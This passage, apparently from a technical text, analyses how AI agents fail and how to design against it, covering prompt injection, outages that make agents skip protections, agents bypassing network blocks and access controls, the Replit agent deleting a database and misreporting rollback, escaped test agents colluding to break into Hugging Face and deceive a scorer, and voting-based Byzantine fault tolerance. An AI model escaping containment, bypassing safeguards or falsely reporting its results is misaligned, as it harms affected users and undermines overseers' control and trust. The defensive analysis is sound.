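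Suppose the employee who refunded a friend has the database password and deletes the refund's intention, votes, commit and result from the log. Every component still works as designed, and the log is as durable and available as before. A driver that restarts without a saved snapshot will replay a history that omits the refund.

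## Failures that fit neither class

Many agent failures are neither plainly operational nor plainly adversarial. An attacker may cause only an ordinary timeout, and an agent may do the kind of damage an intruder would, although nobody intended harm. Intent matters to a designer, but so does whether the fault *adapts*, meaning that it returns in a new form after somebody blocks it, and whether it affects several components at once. Retries work poorly against a fault that adapts, as does voting when the same fault affects every voter.

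### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is an attack that results in an ordinary wrong answer. When a customer plants a false refund policy in a ticket, the model and the harness code are unchanged, and nobody has stolen a key. The payment service receives a well-formed request for 800 euros instead of the correct 80, which is a value fault. The request would look identical if the model had misread the order.

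Reliability engineers can include prompt injection in their own lists of failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) examines the loop in which an agent reads, decides and acts. It lists injected memory alongside stale memory, skipped validation and runaway retries as failures of that loop.

Unlike a misread order, a planted sentence comes from a customer who can adapt by rewording the ticket to get past a filter. The sentence also reaches everything that reads the ticket, including any second model that reviews the agent's proposal. A spending limit that compares the amount with the order's price doesn't use the ticket, so the planted sentence cannot bypass it.

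### Outages that an attacker chooses

Hostile text can also arrive in an error message. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which simulated messages of this kind steered multi-agent systems. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the error messages are genuine, so it needs no hostile text.

Suppose the shop requires a fraud check before every refund, and an attacker makes the checking service unavailable for a minute. The agent receives a truthful error, looks for another way to close the ticket and issues the refund without the check. Ma and colleagues call this a *workflow security downgrade*, in which the agent completes its task but drops a protection that the original procedure required.

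The modeled attacker can cause a limited number of failures in protective services, such as backup, content scanning or access validation, but cannot change the agent's instructions, its tools or the trusted evidence, or trigger the sensitive action directly. Someone who shares infrastructure with the agent might have only this much power.

To measure this effect, seven language models each attempted twelve tasks involving file changes, uploads and database queries. Each task was run without faults, with random faults and with faults aimed at the protective service, for 756 runs in all. The agent dropped a protection after a fault in 9 of 247 random-fault runs (3.6 per cent) and 41 of 249 targeted runs (16.5 per cent). It still completed the task in 39 of those 50 cases, which would have counted as successes in a test of task completion alone.

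The attack explains only part of the lost protection. Agents skipped a required safeguard in 33.5 per cent of runs with no injected fault and 49.4 per cent of targeted runs. Some of the gap between the random and targeted conditions arose because they exposed agents to faults at different rates. Models also differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 targeted runs, while GPT-4.1 mini had already gone without them in 25 of 36 before any outage could have an effect.

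A further experiment suggests that better evidence alone will not fix the problem. Some agents received a digitally signed statement that the protective step had not succeeded. In 68 runs, the agent had valid negative feedback from the tool that verifies signatures and still went ahead with the unprotected action. A signature can establish where a warning came from, but something other than the model has to enforce the warning.

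Ma and colleagues built such an enforcer, ARGUS. It stores the required conditions outside the agent's plan and checks them immediately before each sensitive action, whichever route the agent has taken. In a separate experiment of 864 runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred in runs without the guard. Ma and colleagues note that a gate placed correctly on every route should prevent every loss, so the result is not evidence that a production system would have every route covered.

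Blocking alone also left work unfinished. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with a guard that only refused, and 21 of 33 with one that also explained how to satisfy the missing condition. In a separate scripted test, somebody withdrew or changed a permission after the agent had made its plan. The original guard let through all 112 actions that relied on outdated permission, while a version that rechecked permission at the last moment rejected all 112.

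An outage that an attacker causes is an adversarial fault when classified by intent, but the refund agent's fault model already covers each individual event because it allows for a slow or silent service. The difference is that the attacker chooses when the outage happens and which service it hits. One outage can affect every agent that relies on that service. ARGUS does not need to determine whether the fraud check failed by accident or by design.

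### Harm after a harmless error

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha and colleagues define an accidental meltdown as unsafe behaviour in response to a harmless error, with no hostile input. They built a test environment that produces everyday errors, such as a missing file or web page, a refused permission or a rate limit. Agents then tried to do simple jobs in it, such as summarising a document.

Of 2,000 runs with simulated errors, 1,297 (64.9 per cent) contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The behaviours included searching unrelated files, bypassing access controls, contacting strangers and making false claims about the result. Agents omitted about half of these behaviours from their final reports. The rate depended heavily on the errors, as the same method flagged only three behaviours, two of them minor, in 406 successful runs without simulated errors.

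In a preliminary run, an agent looked for a text file that did not exist on a researcher's website. It then read every text file in the researcher's public code collections, including one that contained a safety test with questions about biological weapons. OpenAI blocked the account behind the agent, and the university administration and campus security eventually became involved.

The 65 per cent figure relies on labels that a language model assigned, using categories that human experts had revised. When Jha and colleagues gave 150 of the meltdown runs to a different model, it also labelled 82 per cent of them as meltdowns. Using the second model's label in every disagreement would lower the rate to about 53 per cent, which is still high. The rate depends more on the mix of errors. In the main GPT-5 experiments, 120 of the 228 error runs for each harness involved a missing web page, and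 an office with different errors could see a very different rate.

Nobody in these runs intended harm, but the fault could still adapt. In a small pilot with Claude Code, an agent looking for a dataset that had never existed found that the network blocked the site it was trying to reach. It stopped and noted the block, but a setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal restarted it. The agent then bypassed the block and saved instructions for doing so in a memory that later agents would read. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions.

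This weakens the assumption that only attackers search for a way around safeguards. Unlike a crashed disk, an agent whose harness tells it to persist may try several routes. Five of the thirteen unsafe behaviours became more common as OpenAI's models grew more capable, and more reasoning effort did not reduce the rate. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on capability is limited outside OpenAI's models.

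Neither reliability scores nor attack defences necessarily cover such failures. An agent that finishes its task by bypassing a permission check would score well on the fault robustness ratio of Rabanser and colleagues, although they measure rule violations separately. Defences against prompt injection assume an attacker, and Jha and colleagues find it unclear whether those defences prevent meltdowns. Stopping the agent after an unusually large number of steps prevented some meltdowns, but in a preliminary analysis it also lost a lot of useful work.

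### A false account from the agent itself

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using it to build an application. He had told the agent to change nothing during a code freeze. According to Lemkin's public posts, the agent then reported that he could not roll the database back, but he later found that the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

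The agent's statement about the rollback could have been a simple mistake about Replit's features. Asking the agent why it said so would not show whether it was a mistake or a lie, because the explanation would be another output of the same model. Either would have had the same effect on Lemkin, who was deciding whether to give up on his data. LogAct accounts for a comparable case, in which an executor logs false results.

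Jha and colleagues recorded a clearer example under controlled conditions. An agent requested a data file but received an ordinary web page, and it treated the page's code as the data. It then produced meaningless statistics and reported the analysis as a success. The number of false or unsupported claims also varied greatly with the harness. When every harness ran GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex accounted for 94 of the 110 such claims, so a different harness may reduce them even with the same model.

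Neither case shows any sign of a fault that adapted to a defence. The more serious problem is a common cause, because the same model chose the action and described it. An operator who checks the agent's work by reading its report has only one source of information, and the only independent check is to look at the database.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed in mid-July 2026 that an autonomous agent system had broken into its infrastructure. The company did not know which model was behind the breach, and the people responding to it saw it as an attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the system carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

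On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. The company had been testing how well its models could exploit software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. For OpenAI, the incident was a failure of containment, because the agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then entered Hugging Face's systems.

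The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks they could not solve honestly.

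Intent is hard to attribute in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". But the agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the attack as outside their task and took part anyway. An excerpt on the discussion page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* shows another agent judging the activity malicious and declining to join. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they worked hard to deceive the scorer and tried to alter their own transcripts. An adversarial fault requires someone who wants to do harm or gain an advantage. A passing score is a kind of advantage, but the definition doesn't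 settle whether an agent counts as "someone".

Faulty test questions triggered this failure, much as the missing file did in *Agent Meltdowns*. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from this group. According to METR, many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had unintentionally been given an impossible task.

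The fault adapted to disruption, and many agents shared it. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the affected internal service in early July after an outage, which happened to erase an earlier message board. Agents had set up a new one by 8 July. Most of the activity came from copies of one internal model, and agents shared their discoveries with each other. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack, so a majority vote among them would probably not have stopped it.

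People had also missed chances to intervene. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* therefore covers containment, monitoring, alignment (getting models to pursue the intended goals) and incident response.

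Most public information about the containment failure comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators spent six days on its premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. AI agents did much of METR's analysis, and METR describes them as often unreliable. METR's investigation did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

### The case for classifying by intention

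After a failure, people have to decide whether to correct a colleague, sue a supplier or call the police, and the choice depends partly on what somebody intended. Intention also helps predict what happens next. A shop that fixes the cents routine can expect it to stay fixed, but a dishonest customer will probably try another wording.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts risks largely by their cause. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) names three categories of new risk from the models inside agents:

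1. Adversarial attacks during training or use, such as poisoned training data or prompt injection through outside content.
2. Models in which someone has intentionally placed a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.
3. Uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example because they satisfy the letter of a goal and miss its purpose.

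The third category treats failures without an attacker as security problems. It includes the harmless errors in *Agent Meltdowns*, the Replit deletion and, from OpenAI's side, the Hugging Face incident. The chosen outage is harder to place. It involves an attacker, which suggests the first category, but NIST's examples in that category involve hostile data, and in this attack the agent receives only a truthful error message.

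Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that unreliable behaviour is a security vulnerability even without adversaries. One of its examples is an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts. If the attempts are independent, a passenger who can ask twice has a probability of $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$ of getting at least one approval. The passenger needs no technical skill and may not be dishonest.

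The Princeton researchers also cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case about wrong advice from an airline's chatbot, as establishing that organisations are legally responsible for what their agents say. If so, operators are responsible even when they meant no harm. Jha and colleagues add that some meltdowns may break laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It is much less clear how a court would treat intent when an agent chose the action and no person asked for it.

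The practical weakness of this classification is that operators may have to respond to a failure before they can classify it. Hugging Face had to stop the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible or what the agents' goal was. A payment service likewise has to accept or refuse a request for 800 euros without knowing why the agent sent it.

### The case for classifying by behaviour

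The alternative is to ask what a faulty part can do, whatever the reason. This suits system design, because a component that receives a bad request can check the request but not the motive behind it. Wang and colleagues take a similar approach with industrial agents. They sort controls by when a check happens, what it covers, which observable fact it uses and how its result changes the run, rather than by broad labels such as "security" and "reliability".

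Pan and colleagues go furthest in treating containment incidents as reliability failures. They define reliability for stated operating conditions, which may include hostile ones, and they count an unauthorised action as a failure even if the final output is correct. They sort failures into four levels, and a single incident can span them. In cyber tests where agents escaped, they identify a failure at each level: the route out of the test environment (technical components), the failure to stop at its boundary (the operating loop), the unauthorised effects on real systems (the agent's conduct), and weak oversight of the test (governance).

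This view usefully gives each problem an owner and a repair. One person can close the route out, and another can add a rule that halts a run. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account. That advice holds for all five failures, including those with an attacker. It also agrees with the responses NIST received. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant to agents but need adapting.

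A critic could object that "reliability failure" is too mild a name for breaking into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. A stronger objection is technical. Reliability engineers normally estimate how often failures occur, but Pan and colleagues decline to derive rates from incident reports because nobody has recorded how many runs passed without trouble. Even an accurate rate would be a poor guide to the behavior of an agent that tries a new route whenever an old one is blocked.

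Classifying faults by behaviour, taken to its limit, would mean treating every fault as Byzantine, with the overhead already described. Limiting what each part can do and documenting the faults that are still possible adds less overhead.

The refund agent's existing fault model covers only the model picking the wrong order or the wrong amount. Given these five cases, it should state that the agent may request any payment its tools allow, try another route after a refusal and report the result falsely, and that every copy may do all of this at once. The shop can write this without deciding whether the cause will be a dishonest customer, a broken web page or the agent's own persistence. The shop then needs a payment limit that no copy of the agent can change, and a way to check refunds that does not rely on the agent's report.

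## Byzantine faults and voting among agents

The shop can't rely on one agent's account of a refund, so it might run several agents on the same ticket and compare their answers. The number of agents it needs depends on what a faulty agent can do. Extra agents may not help at all if they often make the same mistake.

### Crash, omission, value and Byzantine faults

Suppose five agents each read the ticket about order 4417 and send a proposed refund to a program that counts votes. The correct refund is 80 euros. If one agent has a crash fault, it stops, and the program receives four answers. An agent with an *omission fault* keeps working but loses some of its messages, so it may vote on this ticket and miss the next one. A crash is the extreme case, in which the agent loses every message after a certain moment. Neither fault produces a wrong answer, so the program could safely act on the first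 answer it receives.

An agent with a value fault answers on time and proposes 800 euros. The program can no longer trust a single answer and has to compare several. Still, an ordinary value fault is consistent, because everyone who asks the agent gets the same wrong amount. An agent with a Byzantine fault may tell the vote counter 80 euros and the payment service 800, keep silent when silence does the most damage, and coordinate with other faulty agents. (The keeper of a log can likewise show different versions of it to different readers.)

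Byzantine faults include all other kinds of fault, so a design that survives two Byzantine agents also survives two that crash, lose messages or miscalculate. A Byzantine fault can be accidental, as when a damaged network card garbles a message to one recipient but not to another.

### Three generals and one traitor

Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease gave Byzantine faults their name in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In their smallest case, a commander sends an order, either "attack" or "retreat", to two lieutenants. One of the three may be a traitor, and the messages carry no signatures. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they follow the commander's order.

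Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant B is the traitor and tells lieutenant A, "The commander told me to retreat." A now has "attack" from the commander and a report of "retreat" from B. Because the commander is loyal, A has to attack.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders A to attack and B to retreat. B is loyal and truthfully tells A about the order to retreat. A has received the same two messages as before, so A has to attack. B has received "retreat" from the commander and a report of "attack" from A. By the same reasoning, B has to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants follow different orders.

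Extra rounds of messages don't help, because the traitor can keep the two situations looking the same. Adding a fourth general does help. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each passes it on to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three reports it receives. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two true reports against one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and make the same decision.

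Signatures also solve the problem, even with three generals. B cannot forge the commander's signature on an order to retreat. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants show them to each other, see that the commander is the traitor and fall back on an agreed default.

The shop would have this problem if a planning agent told a payment agent to refund the customer but told a bookkeeping agent that it had refused the refund. The accounts would be wrong even though the payment and bookkeeping agents both worked correctly.

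### How many copies each guarantee needs

Engineers write $f$ for the number of faulty copies a design must survive. People often quote the formulas for the total number of copies required without stating the assumptions behind them.

| Task | Copies needed | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-tolerant consensus | $2f+1$ | Faulty copies only stop, and messages may take an unknown time |
| Byzantine agreement | $3f+1$ | There are no signatures, or the network is only partially synchronous |
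| Majority vote | $2f+1$ | A trusted voter counts, and all correct copies give matching answers |

Crash-tolerant consensus keeps the same data on several machines even if some of them stop. Paxos and Raft, which many databases use, tolerate $f$ crashes with $2f+1$ machines. Because $f$ machines may never reply, the protocols must be able to decide after $f+1$ replies. Any two groups of $f+1$ out of the $2f+1$ machines share at least one member, so each later decision includes a machine that has a record of the earlier one.

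If faulty machines can send conflicting messages, a single machine shared by two groups may tell each group something different. When up to $f$ machines can be faulty, the two groups must therefore share at least $f+1$ machines, so that at least one of them is not faulty. With $n$ machines, a decision can rely on only $n-f$ replies, because $f$ machines may never reply. Two groups of that size share at least $n-2f$ machines, so $n-2f$ must be greater than $f$, which means that $n$ must be at least $3f+1$.

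*Partial synchrony* means that messages eventually start arriving within some time limit, but nobody knows when. Signatures don't reduce the number of copies needed in such a network, because a lying machine can sign a different vote for each group, and messages from the honest machines that could expose the contradiction may arrive too late. In a *synchronous* network, where every message arrives within a known limit, signatures do reduce it, as they did for the three generals.

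A majority vote is easier than Byzantine agreement because the copies don't have to agree among themselves. They send their answers to one voter, and $f+1$ matching correct answers outnumber $f$ wrong ones. This works even if the faulty copies are Byzantine, since a copy gains nothing by telling different parties different things when only the voter tallies the answers. But the result depends on the voter working correctly and on the correct answers matching.

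### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting design for business tasks. The name comes from a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. The system splits a job into small actions and, by default, has five agents carry out each one. A Voting Judge then converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar embeddings. If the largest group has at least 60 per cent of the votes, a language model picks the best answer from that group. Otherwise the system adds agents four at a time, up to a total of 13.

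Patel and colleagues argue that they need only $2f+1$ agents because model errors are "incorrect but not adversarial" and can therefore be treated as crash faults. But a fault can be non-adversarial without being a crash, and a wrong answer is a value fault whatever caused it. In one of their examples, four agents agree on a total and the fifth adds up a column incorrectly. The fifth agent votes against the right answer, which a crashed agent could not do.

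If model errors were crash faults, every answer that arrived would be correct, and the judge could accept the first one without a vote. A crash-tolerant protocol such as Raft would not protect against the wrong total either, because it would copy that total to every machine. The number $2f+1$ is still right for this design, but it comes from the majority vote, which needs a trusted voter.

The Voting Judge is therefore a trusted component, and it is more complicated than a vote counter. In the paper's example, it groups "$5M" with "$5,000,000", as a user would want. But an embedding might also place "refund 80 euros" close to "refund 800 euros". If both ended up in one group, the amount would depend on the language model's choice rather than on the vote. That model also reads what the agents wrote, so a hostile agent could agree with the majority and hide an instruction to the judge in its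 explanation. For refunds, the shop could avoid both problems with ordinary code that compares the order number and the amount.

### Five agents with a 5 per cent error rate

The reliability claim rests on a formula for independent errors. If each of five agents is wrong with probability $p$, the probability that at least three are wrong is

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

With $p = 0.05$ this is 0.00116, so five agents that are each wrong once in 20 actions would together be wrong about once in 860.

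The same formula applies when an attacker controls some of the agents and makes them vote for a wrong answer every time. If the attacker controls one of the five agents, only two of the other four have to make a mistake for the majority vote to be wrong.

| Agents the attacker controls | Honest errors that complete a wrong majority | Probability of a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 0.12% |
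| 1 | 2 of 4 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 14.3% |
| 3 | None | 100% |

Under the $2f+1$ rule, a vote among five agents can tolerate two faulty ones, provided the other three are right. But honest agents also make mistakes, and each mistake counts towards the same limit of two. If an attacker controls two agents, the vote can't tolerate a mistake by any of the other three.

Errors that the agents share have a similar effect. Suppose 1 per cent of tickets mislead all five agents at once, and on the other 99 per cent their errors are independent. The probability of a wrong majority is then $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.00116$, or about 1.1 per cent, nearly ten times the original figure. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model of the same form, in which a shared failure changes the error rate of all the workers together. Adding more agents wouldn't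 help with the 1 per cent of tickets that mislead everyone, and a dishonest customer could write such tickets on purpose.

The way a system combines votes also affects how well it tolerates faulty agents. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* considers nine workers in three teams of three, where each team leader can pass on only the team's majority verdict. An attacker can decide the outcome by controlling four workers, two in each of two teams, whereas a direct vote of all nine would require five. If each worker independently makes an error 5 per cent of the time, the direct vote is wrong in about 0.003 per cent of cases and the team vote in about 0.016 per cent. The difference disappears if the leaders pass on the number of votes for each side.

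All these figures count a vote as failed whenever most agents are wrong, which can be too strict. If three agents wrongly propose 8, 60 and 800 euros and the other two correctly propose 80, the right answer still gets the most votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes this point about open-ended reasoning, where wrong answers can scatter while correct ones converge. But an attacker who controls several agents will make them all give the same wrong answer.

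### Checking the 3.4 defects per million

Patel and colleagues report 3.4 defects per million actions with up to 13 agents, 14,700 times better than a single agent. They describe tests on financial documents, customer support and contracts. But they write in their appendix that the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", so they apparently calculated the rates instead of counting defects in those tests. Counting them would have taken millions of actions with known correct answers.

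The calculation also ignores that the system calls in extra agents only when the first five disagree enough. If four or five of them give the same wrong answer, the default threshold accepts it immediately. If errors are independent, at least four of the five agents are wrong in about 30 of every million actions. The true error rate could therefore be almost nine times the reported one if those wrong answers match.

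Shared errors are a bigger problem. For a correlation $\rho$ between the agents' errors, the paper gives the bound

$$P \le (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}} + \rho\,p$$

where $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the result for independent errors. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families. Putting that into their bound for five agents gives about 0.5 per cent, or 5,000 per million. With 13 agents the bound is still about 4,000 per million, because the term $\rho p$ does not shrink as agents are added. They claim that the Six Sigma target can survive a correlation of about 0.99. If one solves their bound for $\rho$ with 13 agents, the limit is about 0.00005. A bound is only an upper limit and the actual rate may be lower, but this one gives no support to the figure of 3.4.

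The rate of contested votes also hints that the errors are not independent. Patel and colleagues report that about 11 per cent of actions produced a contested vote, such as a 3–2 split. If each agent erred independently 5 per cent of the time, two or more of the five would be wrong in only 2.3 per cent of actions. The agents may have struggled with the same actions, or the judge may have treated answers with the same meaning as different. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the agents share.

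### How often models make the same mistake

Several groups have measured shared errors directly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second dataset with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

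Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Replacing agents with more accurate ones should reduce mistakes, but voting may be less likely to catch those that remain.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can make a vote less accurate than its best member. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Some wrong options in a legal test probably look correct, and a shop's refund policy may lead agents to similar shared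 mistakes.

Choosing different models helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their raw answers to open-ended questions together, since texts that share more patterns compress into less space. They also measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten other benchmarks, using a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the pairs whose answers shared the most patterns and 0.086 for the pairs whose answers shared the fewest. Careful selection might therefore halve the shared errors beyond chance. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139.

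*Odds Law* (2026) gives a rough way to convert correlation into a number of useful voters. If the votes of $n$ agents have correlation $\gamma$, their combined vote varies as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent agents. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are worth about ten. At the 0.08 in the Six Sigma paper, five agents are worth 3.8, thirteen are worth 6.6, and no number of agents is worth more than 12.5. The formula describes how much the share of votes fluctuates and doesn't give an error rate directly, but it explains why the benefit of extra agents soon runs out.

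### Stated confidence and CP-WBFT

If one agent is right and four share a mistake, a vote with equal weights will choose the mistake. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, tried to solve this by giving more weight to confident agents. Their method, CP-WBFT, has two versions. In the simpler one, each agent states its answer and its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

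An agent that sees a neighbour with higher confidence adopts the neighbour's answer. The system then selects the answer with the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. Suppose six refund agents propose 80 euros with a confidence of 0.9, and a seventh proposes 800 euros with a confidence of 1.0. If all seven can see each other's answers, the six honest agents will switch to 800 euros. Even if they didn't switch, 800 euros would win, because its average confidence is higher.

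Zheng and colleagues report that the method works with six "malicious" agents out of seven, far beyond the classical limit of fewer than one-third, but these agents ran on a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, while the honest agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. The appendix lists ordinary prompts that ask for a careful answer and includes no instruction to deceive. Its section on attack strategies covers only where the weaker models are placed in the network, for example at the centre or at the edge.

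The questions also favoured the method, because the researchers chose ten from each dataset on which strong models did well and weak ones did badly. The results show that a stronger model can sometimes correct weaker ones that will revise their answers. This finding is useful for understanding value faults, but it cannot show that the method exceeds the classical limit, which applies to agents that may do anything.

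The other version of CP-WBFT trains a small classifier to estimate confidence instead of asking the agent for a number. The classifier uses the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it produces an answer. On the ten mathematics questions, with every agent connected to every other, this version raised the average accuracy from 14.3 to 100 per cent, even though six of the seven agents were the weaker model. A lie in the agent's text would not directly change the estimate. But somebody trustworthy has to run the model and read the activations, which the shop could not do for an agent on another company's servers.

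Confidence can also mislead when agents report it honestly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got the same six questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident in it. The sample is too small to show reliably how often this happens, but the result suggests that weighting votes by confidence can strengthen a shared mistake.

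### Self-Anchored Consensus

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* proposes that the receiver should judge an answer and ignore what the sender claims about it. In this method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), every agent first answers the question and scores its own answer. It then repeats four steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores each answer it receives, using its own model.
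3. It discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It writes a new answer based on its old one and the answers it kept.

$F$ is the largest number of bad neighbours that the design allows for. The network also needs enough connections that discarding $F$ answers never leaves an agent isolated or splits the group. Under these conditions, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantees only the score, so an agent can still keep a wrong answer that the model scores highly.

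The researchers compared CP-WBFT and SAC using seven agents, of which four were strong models, two were weak models and one was an adversary. The adversary sent wrong answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. In a test with 30 commonsense questions, the strong agents ran GPT-5, the weak ones ran GPT-4o, and every agent was connected to every other (a complete graph). Average accuracy under CP-WBFT fell from 69.0 to 14.3 per cent after the agents exchanged answers. Under SAC it stayed at 69.5 per cent.

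The averages apparently include the adversary, which was always wrong, so six perfect agents would score only 85.7 per cent. The 14.3 per cent figure also understates the collapse. CP-WBFT ended with the wrong majority answer on 25 of the 30 questions, even though the strong agents were initially right 85 per cent of the time.

Larger tests had smaller effects in the same direction. The table shows average accuracy before and after the exchange, again with a complete graph.

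| Test | Agents | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 adversary | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| Five full commonsense benchmarks | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 adversary | 46.7% → 34.7% | 46.9% → 48.9% |
| MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 adversary | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| HMMT-25, competition mathematics | 4 strong, 3 adversaries | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

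In the last test, the four strong agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and each answered every question correctly before the exchange. A plain majority vote at that point would have been right every time, by four votes to three. After six rounds of SAC, the majority was right on 93.3 per cent of questions. SAC did far better than CP-WBFT, but counting the first answers and stopping would have done better still in this case. It would also have saved money, because seven agents and six rounds require 91 model calls for each question.

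The comparison is somewhat unfair to CP-WBFT, since the adversary lied about the one number that SAC ignores. An attacker who knew about SAC would write wrong answers that score well, or hide instructions for the scoring model in them. The paper lists testing only one type of attack as a limitation, and warns that an overconfident agent may score correct answers low and discard them. Models that share a mistake will probably also share it when they score answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself.

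### DecentLLMs

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer a question in parallel and separate evaluator agents score the answers. The evaluators give each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. In earlier systems, agents voted on one leader's proposal at a time, so a malicious leader could waste a whole round, and a mediocre proposal could win even when a better answer existed.

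The system combines the scores with a *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If five evaluators score an answer 0, 85, 88, 90 and 92, the average is 71 but the median is 88, so the hostile score of 0 has little effect.

Jo assumes signed messages, a synchronous network, and an honest majority in each group. The first two assumptions let the system use fewer than the $3f+1$ agents required by the classical bound. They are also hard to meet with language models, which can take from seconds to minutes to answer, and the paper recommends a conservative time limit.

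DecentLLMs chose the right answer to 71 of 100 questions from a general knowledge benchmark. Two leader-based methods scored 64 and 50, but Jo simulated them by assuming that a middling answer would win, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision regardless of how many agents were malicious, while the leader-based methods took longer with each consecutive malicious leader.

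Another test started with eight honest evaluators scoring answers to one question, then added malicious evaluators that gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six malicious evaluators but chose the bad one with seven, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest. This can happen because a geometric median over several criteria is less robust than an ordinary median. Seven colluding evaluators give identical scores, so they all pull the result in the same direction, while eight honest ones who disagree about the criteria partly cancel each other out.

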